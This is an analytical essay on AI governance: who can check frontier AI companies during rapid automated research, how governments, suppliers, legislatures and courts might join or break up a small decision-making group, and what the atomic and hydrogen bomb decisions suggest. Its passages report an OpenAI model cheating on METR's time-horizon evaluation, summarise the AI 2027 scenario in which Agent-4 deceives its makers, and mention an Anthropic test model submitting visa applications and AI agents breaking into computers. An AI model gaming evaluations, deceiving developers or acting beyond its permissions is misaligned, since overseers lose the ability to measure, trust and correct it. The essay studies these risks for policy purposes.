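AI companies increasingly depend on sales to help pay for computing power. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026.

Many customers could cancel within weeks, but thousands of businesses would have to act together to have much effect. Most would move to a competitor that is also developing frontier AI, so cancellations could usefully punish one reckless company but would barely slow AI development overall.

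Customers may also find the tools hard to give up. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These researchers are unusually heavy users, but a software firm that has reorganised around such agents might be similarly reluctant to lose them.

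Sometimes the developer ends the relationship. In August, after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, OpenAI said it intended to cut Cursor off (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Because SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor, the decision suggests only that OpenAI could do without one customer, not that it could do without customers in general.

### Suppliers of chips and cloud computing

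A cloud provider can stop a developer fastest, because training stops when the provider turns off the computers. Refusing to deliver new chips works more slowly, since the developer keeps the chips it already has.

Suppliers have strong reasons not to do either. A provider that broke its contract could face a lawsuit and would lose one of its biggest customers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and need AI companies to fill their new data centres. Google also builds frontier AI, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic.

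Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, has similar interests, and The Indian Express reports that its head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. So the supplier that is hardest to replace is among the least likely to refuse to supply a developer. A government could order suppliers to cut a developer off, but then the government would be making the decision.

Suppliers can also help a small group stay in control, as Microsoft helped Sam Altman in November 2023.

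### How short a rapid phase could be

Whether any of these outsiders can act in time depends on how long AI systems would spend rapidly improving one another. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), assuming that AI had fully automated AI research and that the company had no more chips than before. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress would then fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. Their model rests on rough guesses about how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

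Christiano also thinks a year could bring ten years of progress (Zvi). He and many other experts expect AI research to speed up dramatically in 2027 and 2028, according to the introduction to his lectures. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (Zvi). His projection extends far beyond the data, which cover only a few months and consist of grades assigned by Anthropic's own models.

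Limited computing power is the main reason the phase might last longer. An AI system could propose 1,000 experiments in an hour, but if the company's chips can run only 20 a week, the other 980 have to wait. Some ideas can also be checked only with a training run of fixed length, and if that run takes two months, so does the answer, however clever the system is. But a better researcher wastes fewer experiments and finds ways to test ideas on small models first. So a shortage of chips would slow progress, but it is not clear by how much.

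METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Infobae notes that METR changed its view several times while working on this and has little confidence in the finding. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the best evidence of how much time they have to act.

METR's central estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled is also fairly uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on METR's method, and was 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. If 1.4 is right for the whole field, lawmakers have more time than the Anthropic figures suggest, at least for rules that apply to every developer. But a single company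 that pulls ahead could still build transformative AI before those rules take effect.

### Whether a company could stop needing outsiders

A company with a decisive system, one that gives it a large and lasting advantage, might no longer need much from anyone else. If it has enough cash for nine months and the rapid phase takes six, investors who refuse to give it more money would be acting too late. But if it has to double its computing power every three months to keep up the pace, their refusal would slow the company within the first few months.

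The evidence is mixed on which of these is closer to the truth. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that better methods, which don't need new chips, caused much of it. But Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the companies still depend heavily on their investors.

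Automated research also uses a lot of computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A company could have sold some of that capacity to customers, so unless it can get more computers, it loses more revenue as it assigns more research to its own agents.

Customers would probably lose their influence first, because a company can live on savings or new investment while it turns its computers over to research. Investors might come next, perhaps well before the company stops needing their money, because if they think it is about to win, they will compete to fund it on almost any terms. Cloud providers would probably keep their influence longest, since even a decisive system has to run on somebody's computers. A company that owns its data centres, as Google does,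 has already removed that check.

### Rules that take effect automatically

Outsiders could save time by deciding in advance. A law or contract might require the company to stop if a measurement passes a threshold, and to wait until an independent body lets it continue. In the example of the 12-month delay, this would remove the six months lawmakers spent deciding. Outsiders would still need time to learn that a model had passed the threshold and to make the company comply.

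Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed a threshold in its own policy. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version that METR read gave a central estimate only slightly under two, with the caveat that the real figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had found that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

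If a pause depends on whether a number is 1.97 or 2, whoever measures it has a lot of power, and at Anthropic the company itself did the measuring.

Outside tests can fail too. METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated. Metavert lists the result as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. A law that required a pause at 100 hours would have applied only if cheating counted as success, and few legislators would have thought to specify how to score it.

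Limits on computing power are easier to check. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which a company can count. But if methods keep improving, the amount of computing that produces a harmless model this year may be enough to produce a dangerous one next year. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has proposed measuring pace by perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text, at the end of pretraining. This would reflect better methods as well as more computing, but not what a model learns in later stages of training.

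An automatic rule also needs someone who can enforce it over the company's objections. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards by rewriting its own policy. That would have been harder if a cloud provider had agreed to suspend service whenever an independent evaluator reported a breach. But a provider might refuse to sign such a contract, and a false alarm could cost billions of dollars.

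A pause could make things worse if security is poor. Christiano worries that someone might steal a dangerous model while its developer holds it back. The developer would then be level with a less careful rival and would feel it had to end the pause. This is partly why he favors slowing down now and using the time to improve security, so that a later pause could last.

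## How a government can join the small group or break it up

A national government can act against an AI company much faster than a legislature can pass a law. It can cancel contracts, restrict exports, seize documents and prosecute executives, some of which it can start within days. So whether very few people make the key decisions depends a good deal on how the government responds when it learns what a company has built. It could join the company's leaders and help them keep everyone else out, or it could treat them as rivals and stop them.

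It also matters which part of the government finds out, because a president and five advisers can agree to something that Congress and the courts never hear about.

### Why company leaders might bring in the president

Kokotajlo thinks company leaders would tell the president early so that he takes their side against any whistleblower. They would also need his help with security. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose security is typical of a fast-growing technology firm and can't keep out the Chinese state. A real company in that position would want counterintelligence officers and thorough background checks, and would have to get much of this from the government.

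Accepting the help could shut other people out. If the government classifies the project, an employee who describes it to a journalist may be committing a crime, and most members of Congress will have no right to hear about it. The United States built the atomic bomb under similar rules.

Suppose 12 executives make the key decisions at a company, and a regulator with three commissioners can block a release. The president then classifies the project, puts six officials on its management committee and exempts it from the regulator. A head count alone would show an increase from 15 to 18 deciders, but not that the three people who were independent of the project had lost their say.

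### Why a government might stop the company instead

A president may not want a chief executive to own something more powerful than the army. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, and he welcomed this because he trusted an elected government with courts and a legislature more than he trusted a company boss.

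A government can join the small group or break it up only if officials find out in time and understand what they have found. A company that fears a government takeover can delay telling them, or tell only the president.

Taking over a company also does not necessarily break up the small group. If the president puts his own people in charge, the decisions pass from one small group to another. They reach more people only if someone independent of both the president and the company can refuse. Some researchers think most of the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power involves a head of government, which makes the president an odd choice for the main safeguard.

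Officials who expect to use a system have less reason to stop it. That suggests the government will cooperate with companies that give it access and fight those that refuse. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, though they are few and involve a single administration.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and both involve a committee that joins the AI company OpenBrain to the government. In the story, a whistleblower tells the New York Times in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of several officials and the company's leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

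The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 for research. In the slowdown ending, it votes six to four to restrict the system and investigate, so two changed votes would have reversed the result. Outside researchers join the company's safety team, and they show that Agent-4 has been deceiving everyone. The company shuts it down and builds safer successors.

Up to this point, the number of people taking part has grown. Then the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close five competitors' AGI projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, and the leaders of the five companies lose their say in the decisions.

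By the end, the committee controls an obedient superintelligence. The committee's members could rule the world, and a few have considered doing so. In the story, they mostly use their power well and release an AI system to the public.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote this ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises as their first ending, in which the company races ahead. They don't recommend it, and they say they disagree with many of the characters' choices and that the ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could make the AI safe.

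The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, and the committee's vote in it is invented. But it does make the protection argument look less certain, because OpenBrain's leaders don't choose when officials step in. A leak brings officials in while there is still time to change course, though the decision then goes to ten people rather than to a vote in Congress.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

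The clearest conflict between a government and an AI company in 2026 was over who decides how a model may be used. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude went into use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human control, but the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

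In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a few days to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for companies through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed terms for using its models on classified networks.

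Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding it likely that the government had punished Anthropic for its public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon designation made under a different law.

If the Pentagon had immediately got its way, the decision about what the military could do with Claude would have narrowed to a few officials, and Anthropic would have lost the power to refuse. But under Anthropic's terms, the limits were up to Amodei, whom nobody elected. Congress could have settled the matter by defining which kinds of surveillance are lawful, but it took no part.

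The lawsuit brought a judge who answered to neither side into the decision, and she issued an order within 17 days. She could do this because the dispute was public and Anthropic wanted to sue. If a president and a company agree in private, neither has a reason to go to court, and hardly anyone else would know enough to bring a case.

Semafor has also reported that the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic in a dispute over government access to its models. If so, the administration twice used strong powers against a company that would not give it what it wanted. Export controls can cut off foreign customers without a vote in Congress, so this too would have been a narrowing, in which only a few officials gained leverage over the company.

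OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also shows how little one refusal may achieve. The government could turn to another supplier the same evening.

### The White House Accord

The administration was much gentler about safety. On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not imply that a superintelligent system exists.

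The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The document is one page long. Each company promises to do four things:

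- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board receive the auditors' reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

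The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor and choose an easy test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

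The accord lets more people know about key decisions but adds very few who can block them, and perhaps none. An auditor reports to the board committee, which can perhaps stop a training run if the company's rules allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such committees, and at Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the committee's directors.

A firm's public promise to undergo independent audits might give the government some leverage. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a firm that makes this promise and then skips the audits could be doing that. But the commission would have to want to bring the case, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now helping to run the president's AI policy.

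Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have. If its members could block a release and he could not dismiss them, the committee would spread decision-making far more widely than the accord did.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

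Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes part too, according to a Wall Street Journal article relayed by To Thema Online's *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks advise from outside.

The announcement surprised both Congress and Silicon Valley, according to a Politico report cited in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. Four people in the technology industry told Politico that the White House had not informed the industry in general beforehand. The White House may have spoken privately with a few senators or chief executives, but Congress as a body did not help design the group.

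Under its charter, the task force must recommend how government and industry should respond to threats from AI. It must also write a report on the risks that covers civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. The charter also calls for a review of how companies tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. It makes the laboratories "ultimately responsible" for the risks, and officials told the Wall Street Journal that they would leave most of the risk management to the industry.

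Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period ending around 12 February 2027. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will roughly double in that time. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend the period or hand the work to another agency.

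At that meeting, the members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government of incidents.

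The leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Kupor has gone a little further. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he wants the government to be able to verify what auditors tell company boards and to punish violations. He said officials would not simply wait for companies' assurances. If the government tested models itself, it would depend less on what companies tell it. But Kupor opposes a broad slowdown because he thinks other countries would carry on.

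The Force widened the small group somewhat. About a dozen senior officials may now hear about a dangerous model early, and some of them could persuade Trump to act. But the Force reports to Trump and Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and Trump can dismiss nearly all of its members. In 2025 he dismissed both Democratic members of Ferguson's commission, even though Congress designed it to be independent. If Trump and a company head agreed on something, it is hard to see who in the Force would stop them.

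Michael's position is especially awkward. The Pentagon's chief AI officer reports to him, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and that office wants AI to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". Michael also negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. A company that has to report an embarrassing failure will therefore report it to one of its most important potential customers. He may use the information only for safety, but he would still have it the next time the Pentagon wants better terms.

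Trump has said the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but they cannot block its decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Her objection seems right, because a president can abolish what he or a predecessor set up without Congress.

### Why China is different

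In China, a company's leaders have little choice about whether to involve the state. Many large private companies have Communist Party committees, and officials can stop a business with little warning. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine China's leader bringing the country's AI research under state control in 2026 and gathering the best researchers into one collective. In reality, Chinese developers still compete with one another. But the party leadership could overrule any of their chief executives, and the courts and legislature probably wouldn't stop it. The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, or Xi Jinping alone, could make the final decisions.

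China's leaders may still not know what is happening inside a laboratory. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt systems that a company only develops and uses itself. Xi would have to rely on what company managers and lower officials told him, much as an American board relies on its chief executive.

### One Western project or several

If governments get involved, they might merge the leading companies into one project. In the 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought weighed how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

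Merging the American companies into one project would end the race between them, and the project could use its larger lead over China to be more careful. But China might see the project as a threat and race harder. The effect on security is also unclear. The government could protect one project better than five, but that project would be a more tempting target and might develop dangerous systems sooner.

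Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their models, so other people get access to AI that is close to the best. A single project under government control would have less need for customers, and its leaders would have no domestic rival that could expose them or hire away their staff. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging would be a mistake, though they think it matters more to improve whichever arrangement comes about.

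Their conclusion depends on whether one badly run project is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of having reckless leaders, independently of the others:

| Number of projects | Chance that at least one has reckless leaders | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Five projects are about four times as dangerous as one if a single reckless project can do irreparable harm, but far safer if careful projects can restrain a reckless one. The second estimate is too optimistic, because the leaders face the same pressures and might all take the same risks.

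Careful projects can restrain a reckless one only if they can keep up with it. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every two months, a project with a three-month lead could complete tasks about three times as long as its competitors could, and one with a nine-month lead could complete tasks about 23 times as long. Having several projects might therefore give little protection in the final months before transformative AI if one is well ahead.

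A government could also keep the companies separate and apply the same rules to each. Employees could still move to a rival, and officials could compare one company's claims with the others' reports. This seems better than a merger if the officials have real power to refuse and do not all answer to one person.

### What the company heads say they want

Altman has been open to government control for years. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or agree on a limit to how fast AI improves each year. They also wanted an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and test the most advanced systems. Shortly after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, Altman wrote that he had long thought it might be better if governments built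 AGI, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path.

Amodei prefers that several democracies govern AI jointly. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. China would presumably not get a say until it accepted the coalition's terms.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with a separate agency to watch for unsafe projects. He also suggested a body in which many countries would decide how to use the systems. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 for publishing model weights so that a small number of companies would not hold all the power. A year later, however, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

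These AI company leaders may well be sincere, but none of them has given a public body a veto over training or internal use. They could do so by contract, without waiting for a treaty. A government project might also benefit whoever ends up leading it, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where the leading company, OpenBrain, gets its rivals' chips.

Even joint governance could leave very few people in charge. If ten heads of government each cast a vote, only ten people decide, unless their parliaments can instruct or overrule them.

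### How legislators and judges could take part in secret

The US government already has ways to tell legislators and judges secrets without telling the public.

When the US president approves a covert operation, he normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress. In exceptional cases he may tell only eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of those committees. A similar rule for AI could require him or a company to tell these members of Congress before an unreleased model takes over most of the company's research.

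An official can know about a programme and still be unable to influence it. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules stopped him from consulting anyone who was. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued.

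A better version would give perhaps a dozen members of Congress from both parties their own technical staff with security clearances and the right to have those staff test the model. It would also let a majority of those members delay a decision, say for 30 days. Congress would have to create that power by law in advance.

Judges could have a similar role. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to rule on the government's requests for surveillance. It approves the great majority of them and usually hears only the government's side. Still, in 2011 it ruled that part of a National Security Agency programme was unconstitutional, and since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers to argue against the government.

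An AI company might have to persuade such a court before handing its research over to a new model. An advocate with access to the model would argue the other side, and the judge would rule within 14 days. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every two months, it would grow by only about 17% in that time. The judge would certainly depend on experts, and critics would object that she can't assess an AI system. But a chief executive also depends on experts, and they have more reason to please him than the court's experts would have to please the judge.

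All this could involve fewer than a hundred additional people, none of whom would need a copy of the weights. The risk of leaks would rise a little, but the greater danger is that the legislators and judges would get used to saying yes, especially if officials kept telling them that China was about to win.

Trump could take a smaller step without a new law by having companies' incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force also go to the intelligence committees. Congress would still have no veto, but some of its members would know about a problem in time to hold a hearing or issue a subpoena.

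## What the atomic and hydrogen bomb decisions show

In 1945 the US government decided to use the atomic bomb, and in 1950 it committed itself to work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. A small, secretive group made each decision, and most of the files are now open. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo treats the decision to use the atomic bomb as a precedent for AI.

### How officials hid the money from Congress

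The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At first the War Department funded it with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers.

By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues asked congressional leaders for $800 million, and the leaders put it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. That was at most 1.5% of the 531 members. She read the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about the money.

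The arrangement was under strain by February 1945, when Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Patterson had told one House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and the subcommittee had not objected when he refused to answer several other questions.

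Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, objected and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Patterson had told Engel and two colleagues that he didn't know the nature of the project. If that was true, even the official who defended the budget could not have judged whether the money was well spent.

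In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading a committee that investigated waste in war spending, asked Stimson about a plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it belonged to a secret project with a unique purpose, and Truman said that was all he needed to know. The War Department later refused to let his committee visit the site. President Franklin Roosevelt told him nothing about the bomb, even after Truman became vice president in January 1945. Truman learned of it only when Roosevelt died on 12 April and he became president, less than four months before he used it.

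Congress could have cut off the money, and at least two of its members were suspicious. Truman gave up because the country was at war and he trusted Stimson, so his formal authority made no difference.

### What the workers and the Soviet Union knew

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that most people knew only their own part of it. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium, without knowing what the machines produced. Many workers learned that they had been helping to build an atomic bomb only from the news of Hiroshima, so they could not have refused to do it.

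Groves's staff opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks (Aftergood, 2014) but missed the most damaging ones. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 whose writers believed they had stopped spies from passing on anything substantial. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was giving its secrets to the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence had details of the bomb's design before the first test, when most members of Congress didn't know that the bomb existed.

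### Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about ten physicists met in Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If the fusion released heat faster than the burning air lost it as radiation, the fire could spread around the world and kill everyone.

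Hans Bethe calculated that the air would lose heat too fast to sustain a reaction. Teller and two colleagues set out a fuller version of the calculation in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. Even under pessimistic assumptions, heat losses exceeded production by a factor of at least 1.6, and the ratio fell that low only at temperatures an atomic bomb could not reach. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

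Perhaps a few dozen people knew about this risk to everyone on Earth, and they judged it correctly. That counts in favour of small expert groups, since a public vote would not have made the calculations more accurate. But secret calculations could be badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists might have missed the mistake too, but few had the chance to check.

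AI developers would find such a risk harder to calculate. Bethe could use known laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI system will learn in training.

### The Interim Committee and the scientists who disagreed

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise Truman on using the bomb. The Nuclear Museum lists the committee's eight members: Stimson; his assistant George Harrison; Ralph Bard of the navy; William Clayton of the State Department; James Byrnes, who represented Truman; and the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. A Scientific Panel of four project leaders advised the committee: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

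On 31 May Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it on a city. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, others feared that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The group recommended bombing, without warning, a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

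Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. In June the Franck Report, written by a committee under the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited area. The four scientists on the panel rejected the proposal, and the Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June. The panel was supposed to connect the project's scientists with the policymakers, so the dissenters had to persuade four men who had led the work on the bomb.

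The Interim Committee did not fully follow the panel's own advice either. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting their suggestions. The committee reduced this to a remark for Truman to make to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, at the Potsdam conference in July. When Truman told him that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it from his spies.

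Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the project, tried to reach Truman directly. In July he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later.

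These scientists knew about the decision in time and objected to it, but the first bombs were nearly ready, so they could not have stopped the attack by walking out. OpenAI's staff had much more leverage in 2023 because the company still needed their work.

Even a seat on the Interim Committee did not guarantee influence. Bard changed his mind in late June and urged the United States to warn Japan, to no effect. Stimson had more authority and removed Kyoto from the target list against Groves's wishes. Britain had a formal veto under a wartime agreement, but the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record that its government had agreed to the attack by 4 July.

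Truman did not make a separate decision to bomb Nagasaki. An order of 25 July let the air force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, and officers in the Pacific brought the second attack forward by two days because of the weather. On 10 August, the day after that attack, Truman ordered that nobody use another bomb without his approval.

### The Atomic Energy Act and its limits

The attack on Hiroshima ended the secrecy about the bomb's existence. The government published a technical account within a week, and scientists could then campaign in public against a bill they thought would give the army too much control. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946.

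The law gave the project's laboratories and factories to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members. It also created a General Advisory Committee of nine outside experts and a Joint Committee of 18 members of Congress. The commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", so more legislators had a legal right to know about the hydrogen bomb than had known about the atomic bomb.

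But the law made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, so the Joint Committee's members could not tell other legislators or voters what they learned. The law also left the president to decide whether to use a bomb.

Some officials did not think scientists should have a larger role. According to State Department minutes from October 1945, Byrnes, by then secretary of state, said he admired Oppenheimer's scientific work but doubted that Oppenheimer knew the facts about international affairs.

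### How Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb

The law got its first serious test after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb used on Hiroshima. The president apparently first heard of this weapon in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

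The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice, and eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chairman. The *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) show that all eight opposed an all-out effort, though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

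Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the commissioners told Truman that they normally decided on new types of weapon themselves but that this one was too important, so they left the decision to him alone even though most of them opposed the bomb.

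Truman referred the matter to a special committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, defense officials saw all the commission's technical data but gave it almost nothing on the bomb's military value. In January the country's military chiefs wrote a critique of the scientific advisers' report. Lilienthal wanted to send it to Oppenheimer, but Truman considered it confidential, so the scientists had no chance to reply.

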